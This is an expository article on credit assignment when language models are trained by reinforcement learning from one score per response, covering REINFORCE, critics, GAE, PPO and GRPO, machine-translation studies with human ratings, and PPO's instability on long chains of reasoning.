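# Credit assignment errors when language models learn from one score per response

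## How one score changes every token in a response

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from scores on what it does, without examples of correct behaviour to copy. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each action contributed to the score, or reward. For a large language model, the actions are tokens, the words or parts of words that the model produces one at a time. The reward is usually a single number for the whole response, such as a mark on the final answer, a human rating, or a pass or fail from a set of software tests. That number does not show which tokens contributed to it, yet the training update changes the probability of every token in the response. Some of these changes are misattributions, which make tokens that did not help more likely or tokens that did help less likely.

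The term "credit assignment" is older than language models. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) cites Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 about programs that play chess and checkers. Such a game ends in a win or a loss after very many decisions, and the result alone doesn't show which ones were good. Language models now produce sequences far longer than a game of chess. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, reports that a response to a school-level mathematics problem takes about 500 tokens, while a response to a hard competition problem takes 10,000 to 30,000 or more. A model that works through a software task with tools can take dozens of turns and over 100,000 tokens before it gets its one score.

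### Text generation as a chain of decisions

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual way to describe text generation as reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. The action is the next token, which the model picks from a vocabulary of roughly 32,000 to 150,000. The new state is the old text with that token added to the end, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. The policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The reward is typically zero until the response ends, when the whole sequence receives a single number, called a sequence-level reward.

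The route from that number to the individual tokens is short. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Training aims to raise the expected reward J, which is the reward R(y) of each possible response y, weighted by the probability π(y) that the policy produces it. The reward of a given response does not depend on the model's parameters; only its probability does. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, the gradient of the expected reward for a prompt x is

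∇J = E[ R(y) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

This is the policy gradient. To follow it, we sample a response, score it, and raise the log-probability of each of its tokens in proportion to the score. The formula doesn't depend on how the score was produced, so the same method works with a human rater, a checking program or another model.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of methods REINFORCE. His version subtracts a baseline b from the reward R, so that each push is proportional to R − b. A response that scores above the baseline pushes up the probability of all its tokens, and one that scores below it pushes them all down. Williams also treated the case in which a single reward arrives at the end of an episode of many steps, as with a language model. He proved that the average update never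 points against the gradient of expected reward, provided that the baseline does not depend on the output being scored. The proof does not cover individual updates. In practice he found the episodic version especially slow, which he thought unsurprising because it works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

### Value, advantage and the critic

Describing a better division of the score requires three quantities, which Schulman and colleagues define as expectations under the current policy. The value V of a state is the expected reward if the policy continues from there. The value Q of an action is the expected reward if the policy takes that action and then continues as usual. The advantage, A = Q − V, is how much better the action is than what the policy does on average from the same point. A gradient step should make actions with a positive advantage more likely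 and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In plain text generation, a token's advantage is simply the value of the text after it minus the value of the text before it. If one adds these differences over a response of T tokens, the intermediate values cancel:

R − V(x) = A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T

The left-hand side is what REINFORCE applies to every token when the baseline is the value of the prompt, so each token receives its own advantage plus those of all the other tokens. On average, these extra terms don't change the gradient. The advantages of earlier tokens are already fixed when the model picks the current one, so they act like part of the baseline. The advantages of later tokens average to zero because the value already accounts for what the policy tends to do next. In any single response, though, the extra terms can easily be much larger than the token's own advantage.

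Nobody knows the true values, so some methods train a second model, the critic, to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. Actor-critic training uses the critic's predictions to set how strongly to reinforce each action, and the policy is the actor. Schulman and colleagues, who worked on simulated walking robots, proposed a way to combine these predictions with the rewards that actually arrive. They first compute a prediction error at each step, which is the reward at that step plus the predicted value of the next state minus the predicted value of the present one. An action's advantage estimate is the sum of the error at its step and all later errors, with each error's weight λ times the previous one's (a discount factor also applies, but language-model training commonly sets it to 1). At λ = 1 the predictions about later states cancel, and the estimate is the actual return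 minus the critic's value for the present state. At λ = 0 the estimate is only the present step's error, so it relies on the critic's prediction for the next state in place of all later rewards.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an actor-critic method that uses this estimator to give each token its own advantage. It also limits how far one update can move the policy. PPO computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. Once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1 in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the objective. According to Yang and colleagues, the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning on large language models was InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, which used PPO.

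Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three of eight responses are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Every token in the three right responses gets an advantage of about +1.29, and every token in the five wrong ones gets about −0.77. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every token's advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The group mean includes the response's own reward, which violates Williams's condition on the baseline, but without the division by the standard deviation, this only shrinks the average update by one over the group size, or an eighth here.

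Training without a critic saves memory. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO needs two sets of model weights in memory, the current policy and a reference copy, while PPO also needs a value model. Yang and colleagues add that a language model can restart from any prompt any number of times, so many samples that each take little compute can replace a critic's predictions. They say these two facts explain why methods without a critic have become the default for language models, although actor-critic methods dominate elsewhere in reinforcement learning.

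### A search query and an answer

In an invented example, a model answers questions by writing a search query, reading the results and then writing an answer. *CriticSearch* (2025) describes a GRPO set-up for search agents like this one, which updates the model on the reasoning, the query and the final answer together, and skips only the text that the search engine returned. For simplicity, the example treats the whole query as one action and the whole answer as another.

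Half of the model's queries are good. It goes on to answer correctly after 60% of good queries and after 20% of bad ones. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, so the expected reward is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, which serves as the baseline. A good query lifts the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6 and has an advantage of +0.2. A bad one has −0.2. With one score per response, four things can happen:

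| Query | Answer | Share of responses | Push on every token | True advantage of query | True advantage of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | right | 30% | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| good | wrong | 20% | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| bad | right | 10% | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| bad | wrong | 40% | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

In each row, the two true advantages add up to the push, as the identity above requires. But the query receives the whole push instead of only its own part. Training therefore lowers the probability of a good query when a wrong answer follows it, which happens to 40% of good queries. It also makes a bad query more likely if a lucky answer follows. These two cases make up 30% of all responses, so 30% of the updates to queries have the wrong sign.

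With enough samples, however, the errors cancel and the averages are right. A good query gets +0.6 in 60% of cases and −0.4 in the other 40%, so its average is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = +0.2, which is its true advantage. A bad query gets +0.6 in only 20% of cases, so its average is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = −0.2, also its true advantage.

The number of samples needed depends on how large the signal is relative to the noise. The updates from four good queries still add up to a negative push about 18% of the time, and those from sixteen do so about 6% of the time. The signal also changes as the model learns, because an advantage is measured against the policy's current average score. Once 90% of the queries are good, this baseline is 0.56 and a good query's average advantage has fallen to +0.04, although the query is no worse than before. Good queries still fail to produce a right answer 40% of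 the time, and 38% of all updates now have the wrong sign. A bad query's average advantage is larger in size, at −0.36, but the model seldom writes one.

### What averaging cannot repair

Suppose the same model has a critic whose only error is to value the state after a bad query at 0.5 instead of the true 0.2, perhaps because the search results look relevant but are not. At λ = 0, the update relies wholly on the critic's prediction, so a bad query gets 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1 every time, and averaging over more samples does not change that.

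The model still learns to prefer good queries, but about four times more slowly. Good queries still get an advantage of +0.2, and because the probabilities of the two kinds must sum to 1, learning depends on the gap between their advantages. That gap should be 0.4 and is now 0.1. Learning reverses only if the critic rates the state after a bad query above 0.6, the true value of the state after a good one.

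An error in the baseline cancels out of the average update. Suppose there is no critic and someone sets the baseline to 0 instead of 0.4. Good queries then get +0.6 on average and bad ones +0.2, so the gap is still 0.4. The error cancels because the baseline multiplies ∇ log π(a) by the same number for every possible action. Weighted by how often the policy takes each action, these terms sum to that number times Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The critic's prediction about the state *after* the query is different for each query, so it does not factor out of the sum, and an error in it stays in the average.

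The next table gives figures for both kinds of error. Its last two columns describe the change, in units of the learning rate, that one sampled response makes to the log-odds of a good query when good and bad queries are equally likely.

| What multiplies the query's update | Good query, average | Bad query, average | Mean change | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus 0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
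| Reward minus 0 | +0.6 | +0.2 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| Reward minus 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.7 | 0.100 | 0.113 |
| Correct critic, λ = 0 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Critic that says 0.5 after a bad query, λ = 0 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.025 | 0.006 |

A poor baseline doesn't change the mean update, but it raises the variance, which is how widely individual updates scatter around that mean. With a baseline of 0, training needs almost twice as many samples for the same precision. The faulty critic's updates scatter very little, but their mean is wrong, an error called bias. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than variance because even with unlimited samples, a biased method may end up at a poor solution "that is not even a local optimum".

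In the fourth row, a correct critic removes the noise altogether, at least in this toy case. Real critics fall somewhere in between, and λ sets how much weight their estimates get. In the example, the average push on a bad query is 0.1 − 0.3λ, which is positive when λ is below one third and negative above that. It reaches the true value of −0.2 at λ = 1, where only the actual reward counts and the noise returns in full. The critic also learns from outcomes, so its error, and the bias it causes, may fade as failures after bad queries accumulate.

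### Four causes of a wrong update

An update can favour the wrong text for four reasons, which call for different repairs.

Chance in finite samples helps explain the 30% of query updates that have the wrong sign. The method is right on average, and more samples or a better baseline reduce the damage. Longer tasks make the problem worse. Zhang notes that when one score covers a long task with tools, dozens of correct actions can get the same penalty as a single wrong call before them. Errors due to chance can also become permanent. Williams described a simple REINFORCE algorithm that chooses between two actions and always settles permanently on one of them. Its expected movement is always towards the better action, but there is always some chance that it settles on the worse one. An unlucky run can make a good action so rare that the policy hardly ever samples it again, so it gets little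 evidence to correct the mistake.

A biased estimator is wrong even on average. The faulty critic is one example, and GRPO's division by response length can be another. More samples reduce the noise in the estimate but not the bias. Fixing the bias requires changing the estimator, for example by training a more accurate critic or relying more on observed rewards.

Updates can also spread through shared parameters. The worked example treated the probability of a good query as a dial that training turns on its own, but a language model has one set of parameters for all text. A small step that reinforces token y with advantage A and learning rate η also changes the log-probability of any other token z, in its own context, by approximately

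η · A · ∇ log π(z) · ∇ log π(y)

The last two factors form a dot product, which is large when the two tokens depend on the parameters in similar ways. If a bad query and a good one share most of their words, correctly penalizing the bad query can also make the good one less likely. This can happen even when the advantage is exactly right and the sample is arbitrarily large, because the error arises after credit has been divided, when a correct update to one piece of text also changes the probability of another.

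Finally, the score itself may be wrong. Suppose the verifier, the program or model that marks answers right or wrong, accepts 60% of the wrong answers that follow bad queries, perhaps because they sound confident, and makes no other mistakes. Bad queries now earn a reward 68% of the time and good queries 60%. A perfect critic would correctly assign bad queries the higher expected reward, and training would teach the model to write them. The repair has to start with the verifier, because the error is in the reward rather than in how it is divided among the tokens. Finer credit assignment cannot correct this error and may speed up the damage, since it trains the model more efficiently to produce whatever the verifier accepts.

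## Machine translation trained on ratings, and the first critics for text

Machine translation researchers ran into these problems years before InstructGPT. They could score translations quickly with BLEU, an automatic metric that measures how many of the words and short phrases in a translation also appear in a human reference translation. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes translations that are too short.

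Ordinary supervised training teaches the model to predict each word of the reference translation from the reference words before it, not to optimize BLEU. When the model translates on its own, it has to continue from its own words, and one early mistake can lead to others. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch by training the model on its own translations, with BLEU as the reward. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues did this with REINFORCE in 2015, but REINFORCE updates are very noisy.

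### A critic that reads the reference translation

To reduce the noise, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) added a critic in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*. The actor reads the source sentence and writes a translation. The critic is a second network of similar design that reads the reference translation instead of the source, along with the actor's words as they are produced. At each position, it estimates Q for every word in the vocabulary, where Q is the expected score if the actor chooses that word. The critic is used only in training, so the finished system can translate text that has no reference.

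In one of their examples, the reference translation of a German sentence was "and there's one I want to talk about". The actor's version began "one of them I want to tell". Where the actor chose "tell", the critic gave its highest value to "talk", the word in the reference. This is much more detailed feedback than one score for the whole sentence, although "tell you about" would also have been a good translation.

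REINFORCE adjusts the probability of the words that the actor sampled. The update used by Bahdanau and colleagues covers every word a in the vocabulary at every position t:

Σₜ Σₐ Q̂(a) · ∇π(a | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Q̂ is the critic's estimate. The update shifts probability from words with low estimates to words with high ones, whether or not the actor wrote them. It is less noisy than REINFORCE's update if the critic is exact, but an inexact critic biases it, as in the search example.

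Much of the design therefore went into keeping the critic accurate. Bahdanau and colleagues scored each unfinished translation and rewarded each new word by how much it changed the score. These rewards add up to the final score, so the best policy stays the same, but the critic gets information at every step. They trained the critic to match each word's reward plus the average value of the possible next words, as estimated by a second copy of the critic that changed slowly. They also added a penalty that pulled the values at each position towards their mean, because the critic could otherwise badly overrate words that the actor rarely chose.

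The table shows BLEU scores on test data when the model picks the most probable word at each step. The German–English data had about 153,000 sentence pairs from TED talks, and the English–French data had more than 12 million. The middle column is REINFORCE with the critic's values used only as a baseline.

| Task | Supervised training | REINFORCE, critic as baseline | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
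| German–English, first model | 19.33 | 22.24 | 21.66 |
| German–English, stronger model | 25.82 | 27.42 | 27.27 |
| English–French (both methods also kept some supervised training) | 29.33 | 29.83 | 30.85 |

Both methods improved on supervised training. With beam search, which keeps several candidate translations and selects the best, the gains from actor-critic training shrank to 1.0, 0.2 and 0.4 points. On the small German–English data set, the critic did slightly better as a baseline than as a replacement for the observed reward. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that noisier updates prevented overfitting. That effect would make it hard to judge the critic by its test scores. The larger English–French experiment gave clearer support for using the critic's values directly.

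They also tested giving the reward only at the end of the translation. In the first ten passes through the German–English data, the best validation score fell from 23.16 to 22.61, a fairly small loss compared with those from other changes. The score was 20.55 without the penalty on overrated words, 16.36 when the critic learned from the final outcome instead of from its own next-step predictions, and 8.14 when the slow copy of the critic tracked the main one immediately. The late reward may have done little damage because the critic could still compare each word with the reference before any reward arrived.

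### Ratings without a reference

A person who uses a translation service can rate a translation but usually can't supply a correct one. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) studied this situation in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, where the model produces only one translation of a sentence and receives one score for it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a twenty-word sentence has about 10⁹⁴ possible translations.

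They first adapted the critic of Bahdanau and colleagues but could not get reasonable results. Without the reference translation that the original critic used, the adapted critic had to evaluate a translation from the source sentence alone, which is close to having to translate the sentence itself. It also no longer received a reward at each step, because raters score only finished translations.

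Third, the critic overestimated the values of rarely chosen words. The update adjusts every word in the vocabulary, but the actor writes only one word at each position, so the critic seldom gets feedback on its estimates for the others. If the critic overrates a rare word, the update makes that word more likely based on that estimate alone. Nguyen and colleagues warned that such biases could drive the model "to wrong optima". The penalty in the earlier design limited the problem, but they considered it an ad hoc fix that added settings to tune.

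Their replacement critic values only the prefix, meaning the source sentence and the words written so far. It does not compare candidates for the next word. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The model receives a source sentence and samples one translation.
2. A rater gives the whole translation a score R.
3. For each word, the critic predicts the final score from the prefix before that word. This prediction is V(prefix).
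4. The update changes the word's log-probability in proportion to R − V(prefix).
5. The critic's own update moves each of its predictions towards R.

Suppose a six-word translation gets a score of 0.3 because the fourth word is wrong. The critic predicts 0.5 before each of the first four words and 0.3 after the mistake. The first four words then get a weight of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the last two get 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. REINFORCE with a fixed baseline of 0.5 would penalize all six. The critic removes the penalty from the words after the mistake, but the three good words before it still get the same penalty as the mistake. Only other samples, in which the same opening leads to a better ending, can cancel out that penalty.

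This division of credit is cruder than the one Bahdanau and colleagues attempted, but much safer. V(prefix) is only a baseline, so errors in it do not bias the update. Using it this way corresponds to λ = 1 in the estimator of Schulman and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues also preferred it because a rare word hardly affects the value of a prefix. If a word has a probability of 1 in 10,000, overrating it by 0.5 changes the prefix's value by only 0.00005. PPO's critics for large language models also estimate the value of prefixes.

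The experiments used sentence-level BLEU in place of human ratings. After supervised training on TED talks, the model made one pass through about 165,000 source sentences, with one rating for each. The average sentence-level BLEU of its sampled translations rose by 2.82 points for German–English, from 38.26, and by 1.08 for Chinese–English, from 32.79. These gains mostly reflect improvement on familiar material, because the model had already seen over 95% of the sentences in supervised training. On unseen test sentences, BLEU for the whole text rose by 1.82 points for German–English and 0.86 for Chinese–English. Another supervised pass over the same training sentences, using reference translations instead of ratings, raised it by less for German–English (1.48) and more for Chinese–English (1.18).

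### Three kinds of simulated noise

Real raters are less consistent than BLEU, so Nguyen and colleagues distorted the scores in three ways before passing them to the model. They always measured the results with the undistorted score.

Coarse ratings imitate a star scale. The formula multiplies a score between 0 and 1 by a whole number g, rounds the result, and divides by g, which leaves g + 1 possible levels. Training with six or more levels worked as well as training with exact scores. Even with two levels, 0 and 1, the models improved by at least a point.

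To simulate high-variance ratings, they measured how much people disagree about the same translation, using 7,200 sentences that several crowd workers had each scored out of 100. People disagreed little about very bad and very good translations and most about those in the middle. The standard deviation is about 0.64 times the average score when that score is below 50, and about 0.67 times the distance from 100 when it is above. Each simulated rating is drawn from a normal distribution centred on the true score, with this standard deviation. A multiplier λ, unrelated to the critic's λ, scales the variance. At λ = 1, the variance matches the human data, and ratings of a translation with a true score of 50 have a standard deviation of more than 30 points.

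Variance in the ratings was the most harmful of the three distortions. Up to about 20% of the human level of variance had no effect on the gains. At the full human level, the gains fell by about 30% for both language pairs. Beyond that they fell quickly, although the models still ended above their starting point.

Skewed ratings come from people who are consistently harsh or generous. The formula raises the score to a power ρ, which lowers ratings when ρ is above 1 and raises them when ρ is below 1. For most values of ρ, the models kept at least 90% of their gains. At ρ = 4, a score of 0.3 becomes 0.008, which leaves little to learn from, and the gain for Chinese–English fell by 35%.

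These results are encouraging for ratings that are wrong at random. The high-variance ratings are right on average, so their errors partly cancel, like the chance errors in a finite sample. A skewed rater still ranks any two translations in the right order. But neither model includes a rater who reliably prefers a particular bad translation, because the added noise depends only on the score a translation deserves, not on its wording. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged that real noise probably depends on the input. Errors that favour the same text every time do not cancel, as with the faulty verifier in the search example.

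### Ratings from real people

Shoppers on eBay could see a product's original title next to its machine translation and rate the translation from one to five stars. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used 148,000 such ratings of 69,412 titles translated from English into Spanish. The model learned from stored ratings of an older system's translations, so it could not try new translations and have shoppers rate them.

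The shoppers' stars barely reflected translation quality. When three bilingual annotators re-rated 1,000 of the titles, their average scores did not correlate with the shoppers' (rank correlation −0.05). The annotators gave an average of 4.66 to one translation of a listing for bean seeds that shoppers had given one star. The annotators also agreed poorly with each other, which suggests that product titles, often strings of keywords, are hard to rate. Shoppers may also have been responding to the picture, the product or the purchase.

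Training directly on the star ratings gave a BLEU score of 28.19, against 28.38 before training. Training on randomly shuffled ratings also gave 28.19, so the model had learned nothing from the real ones, though its score had fallen only slightly.

A second method did show harm. It scored translations that no shopper had seen, using a reward model, a network that learns to predict ratings. BLEU stayed about the same at 28.41, but the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference translation rose from 57.6 to 64.3 per 100 words. The predicted user rating still went up, because the reward model greatly overrated translations with serious faults. Dividing the reward more precisely among the words would not have helped, since the reward was wrong.

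The same data produced large gains when the researchers ignored the ratings and trained the model on the older system's translations as references, which raised BLEU to 34.47. Training only on five-star translations gave 34.35, and training on a random selection of the same size gave 34.16. These differences were not statistically significant. The gains evidently came from seeing product titles, which the model's earlier training had not included.

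More careful ratings worked better. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, asked university students who knew German and English to judge 800 translations of TED talks. Sixteen students rated single translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen chose the better of two. Agreement was similar for the two tasks, at 0.23 and 0.24 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some students gave higher marks than others, and correcting for this raised agreement on the five-point scale to 0.28. Keeping only the eight most self-consistent students raised it to 0.51.

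Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the corrected five-point ratings raised BLEU from 27.0 to 28.1. A reward model trained on pairwise choices reached 27.8, and one trained on BLEU scores for the same translations reached 28.2, so the students' ratings were nearly as useful as the automatic score. Eight hundred translations are too few to train a reward model, so about four fifths of its training batches came from other text with automatic scores. The ratings therefore can't account for the whole gain of 1.1 points.

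Real ratings helped when bilingual students were given instructions for rating and the researchers corrected for differences between raters. Star ratings from shoppers brought no improvement at best. Even the students' ratings helped much less than a plentiful, accurate reward. In the same experiment, a model that could have any translation scored against a reference reached 32.5.

### Rewards for parts of a translation

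All these ratings covered whole translations. The eBay study also tried a reward for individual words, derived from searches. A shopper typed a query in Spanish, the site translated it into English to find matching products, and the shopper clicked on one of the translated titles. Kreutzer and colleagues reasoned that a good title should contain the shopper's own words. If someone searched for "candado" (a lock), the title should contain "candado" and not "cerradura", another Spanish word for a lock. Each word in the title therefore earned 1 if it appeared in the query and 0 otherwise, with some allowance for variant spellings.

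With word rewards, 68% of query words appeared in the translated titles, compared with 63% after training on the same titles without them and 46% for the original model. The word rewards raised BLEU only from 34.39 to 34.52, so nearly all of the six-point BLEU improvement over the original model again came from training on product titles. The word rewards taught the model which of several possible words to use, which is hard to learn from a rating of the whole title.

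These rewards were also incomplete. A title needs many words that no shopper types into a search box, and those words received no reward. Training also had to include supervised learning, since the model would otherwise have learned to produce only query words. The training method assigned credit correctly according to the reward, but the reward was a poor measure of a good title.

In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation*, Lam, Kreutzer and Riezler (2018) instead asked for ratings of unfinished translations. Their system requested a rating whenever the model's uncertainty about its words rose well above its running average, and again when the translation was finished. Simulated raters compared each partial translation with the reference cut to the same length. With about five ratings per sentence, BLEU on French–English news commentary rose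 by 2.18 points, compared with 0.55 for Nguyen and colleagues' method, which used one rating per finished sentence.

A rating of a prefix isn't affected by the words that come later, so it narrows down where a mistake occurred. But the comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the system of Lam and colleagues also received about five times as many ratings, updated after each one, and kept highly rated openings to build on. More ratings did not reliably help within their system. On validation data, sixteen requests per sentence gave a slightly higher BLEU score than five, but a lower score on a measure based on matching characters.

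### The dispute over what the models had learned

By the end of the decade it was unclear how much reinforcement learning had contributed to translation. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) described the training as unstable but reported a state-of-the-art result on a Chinese–English test. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) described stronger systems as difficult to improve with reinforcement learning, and noted that the BLEU gains it produced in Google's 2016 translation system had not shown up in human evaluation.

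Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) raised a more basic objection in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a German–English model with REINFORCE and a reward based on BLEU, which raised its test score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every word, the score rose almost as much, to 30.72. A constant reward contains no information about which words are good, so the second gain cannot have come from credit assignment, and the first may not have either.

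Their explanation is that training made the model's probabilities more "peaked", or concentrated on the words it already preferred. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%, and every choice receives a reward of 1. Each time the model samples the likely word, that word's log-odds rise by 0.1 (in units of the learning rate), and each time it samples the other, they fall by 0.9. The average change is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. But with only five samples, there is a 59% chance that the unlikely word never comes up, and then the likely word only gains probability. The same context seldom appears more than a few times when a translation model is trained, so the probabilities become more peaked in most contexts.

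The same scarcity of samples limits what a model can learn, even when the reward is good and credit is assigned correctly. In simulations with a vocabulary of about 30,000, REINFORCE moved the correct word into first place within 100,000 steps only if the word had started second. A word that started below fourth place hardly gained at all, even after a million steps, because the model almost never sampled it. In the real model, about half of the correct words that were not already in first place ranked fourth or lower.

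Choshen and colleagues also examined a popular alternative to REINFORCE that the eBay study had used in some of its training. This method samples several translations, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 within the sample, and maximizes the average reward under the rescaled probabilities. They proved with a small example that the method is another biased estimator and does not maximize the expected reward. The example has one parameter, whose best value is 0.25, but the method settles at about 0.295.

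Kiegeland and Kreutzer replied in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021). Kreutzer had co-written both studies of human ratings, and the one with students already provided evidence against the broadest form of the objection, that the reward doesn't matter. With the same learning method, the model scored 32.5 with an accurate reward, 28.1 with the reward model trained on five-point ratings and 27.8 with the one trained on pairwise choices, so the quality of the reward made a considerable difference.

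Subtracting a baseline also tests whether a model's gains depend on the information in the reward. The subtraction should leave the average update unchanged, but when Choshen and colleagues subtracted a constant that brought the average reward to zero, their model stopped improving. They took this as a sign that its earlier gains had not depended on that information. The student study subtracted a running average of the reward, Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the critic's prediction, and the models still improved in both cases. A constant reward could not have produced those gains, because the subtraction would soon have reduced every update to almost nothing.

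Some of the improvement that Nguyen and colleagues measured may still have come from the model putting more probability on words it already preferred. Their sentence-level score used translations sampled at random from the model, and a model with more concentrated probabilities makes fewer random errors. When they started from a poorly trained German–English model, this score rose by 7.07 points. BLEU on unseen sentences, for which the model always picked its most probable word, rose by only 1.61 points, while one more pass of supervised training raised it by 3.94. Familiarity with the training sentences could also explain part of the gap between the 7.07-point and 1.61-point gains.

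The two sides' models also had different amounts left to learn. Choshen and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the same text they had used for supervised training, so their model had little left to learn from the reward. The model in the student study had to adapt from general text to TED talks, where supervised training with references could have raised its score by as much as 7 points.

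## PPO's critic on long chains of reasoning

Nguyen and colleagues' translation critic predicted a rating from part of one sentence. In a reasoning model, PPO's critic also predicts a score from unfinished text, but that text can be thousands of tokens long, and PPO's usual settings rely far more heavily on the critic's predictions. Without an accurate critic, PPO has little basis for giving one token more credit than another.

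### How far a final reward reaches

Generalized advantage estimation is the weighted sum of prediction errors that Schulman and colleagues proposed and PPO uses. For a response of T tokens without discounting, the formula is

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + … + λ^(T−t) δ_T, where δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the text before token t, and rₜ is the reward at that token, which is zero until the last one. A low λ gives less noise but more bias if the critic is wrong. The final reward appears only in the last error, so it reaches a token n places earlier with a weight of λⁿ:

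| Tokens before the end | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 1 |

PPO's advantage estimate for a token is a weighted average of the actual result and the critic's predictions after that token, minus the critic's prediction before it. At λ = 0.95, a common default, the next 20 predictions carry 64% of the weight. For most tokens in a long response, PPO therefore compares the critic's rating of the current text with its ratings over the next few dozen tokens, and the actual result has little effect on the estimate. This would be harmless if the critic were exact, because its predictions would already reflect how often each continuation succeeds.

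The critic's training has the same problem. The target for each prediction is usually the advantage estimate plus the prediction itself, so at λ = 0.95 the targets for early text consist almost entirely of the critic's later predictions. Information about whether the answer was right therefore takes many updates to spread from the end of the response to the early predictions.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trace the default to simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode and their total is noisy. A reasoning model gets one score at the end, so there is less noise to remove, but the score has to be passed back through many more steps.

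Changing λ can make a large difference to how well PPO works. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares PPO with GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but nearly as well at λ = 1. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) cites two replication projects that got good results with PPO at λ = 1. Open-Reasoner-Zero found it stable, and Logic-RL found it significantly better than GRPO. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead reports that PPO was unstable at λ = 1 and stable below it, but those runs used only four and eight training problems.

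### A critic that starts as a reward model

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance trained a model with 32 billion parameters on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. Under standard PPO, its accuracy fell as soon as training began and its responses became much shorter. The checking program scored only the final answer, so it was unlikely to reward responses for being short. The researchers therefore looked for the cause in the advantages.

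Researchers traced PPO's problem with long chains of reasoning to the critic's starting point. Practitioners often start the critic as a copy of a reward model, since both read text and produce a number. But a reward model learns to score a response only at its last token, so it tends to give unfinished text a low score, and a lower one the more text is missing. A critic should predict the final reward, which doesn't become more likely just because the text gets longer.

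A critic copied from a reward model gives higher ratings as the response grows, so nearly every token appears to be an improvement. Generalized advantage estimation adds these false improvements together. Yuan and colleagues found that the upward bias was largest in the earliest tokens and concluded that it led the model to write shorter responses.

They say little about how a bonus for early tokens would shorten a response, but an invented example shows one possible way. Partway through a solution, a model can answer at once with a 30% chance of being right, or reason for another 1,000 tokens with a 50% chance. It nearly always continues, so the true value of the text so far is about 0.5. The critic rates it at 0.1, and its ratings then climb steadily to 0.5 by the end.

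Answering at once earns an average reward of 0.3, which is 0.2 above the critic's rating of 0.1. If the model continues, the critic's rating rises by only 0.0004 per token. At λ = 0.95, the advantage estimate for continuing captures about twenty tokens of that rise, or +0.008, so the update favours answering at once, although continuing earns a higher average reward of 0.5. At λ = 1, the estimate for continuing averages 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4 and the estimate for answering at once still averages +0.2, so the update favours continuing. The critic's low rating causes harm here only because the real outcome doesn't correct it at λ = 0.95.

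Yuan and colleagues made two repairs, the first of which was to pretrain the critic. They froze the policy, sampled responses from it, and trained the critic on the actual results before starting reinforcement learning. The critic's error fell quickly and then more slowly. They interpret this as the critic first learning the general range of the rewards and then which tokens are better. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, AIME accuracy rose from 20.6% with 50 pretraining steps to 30.1% with 100, then fell to 25.1% with 150.

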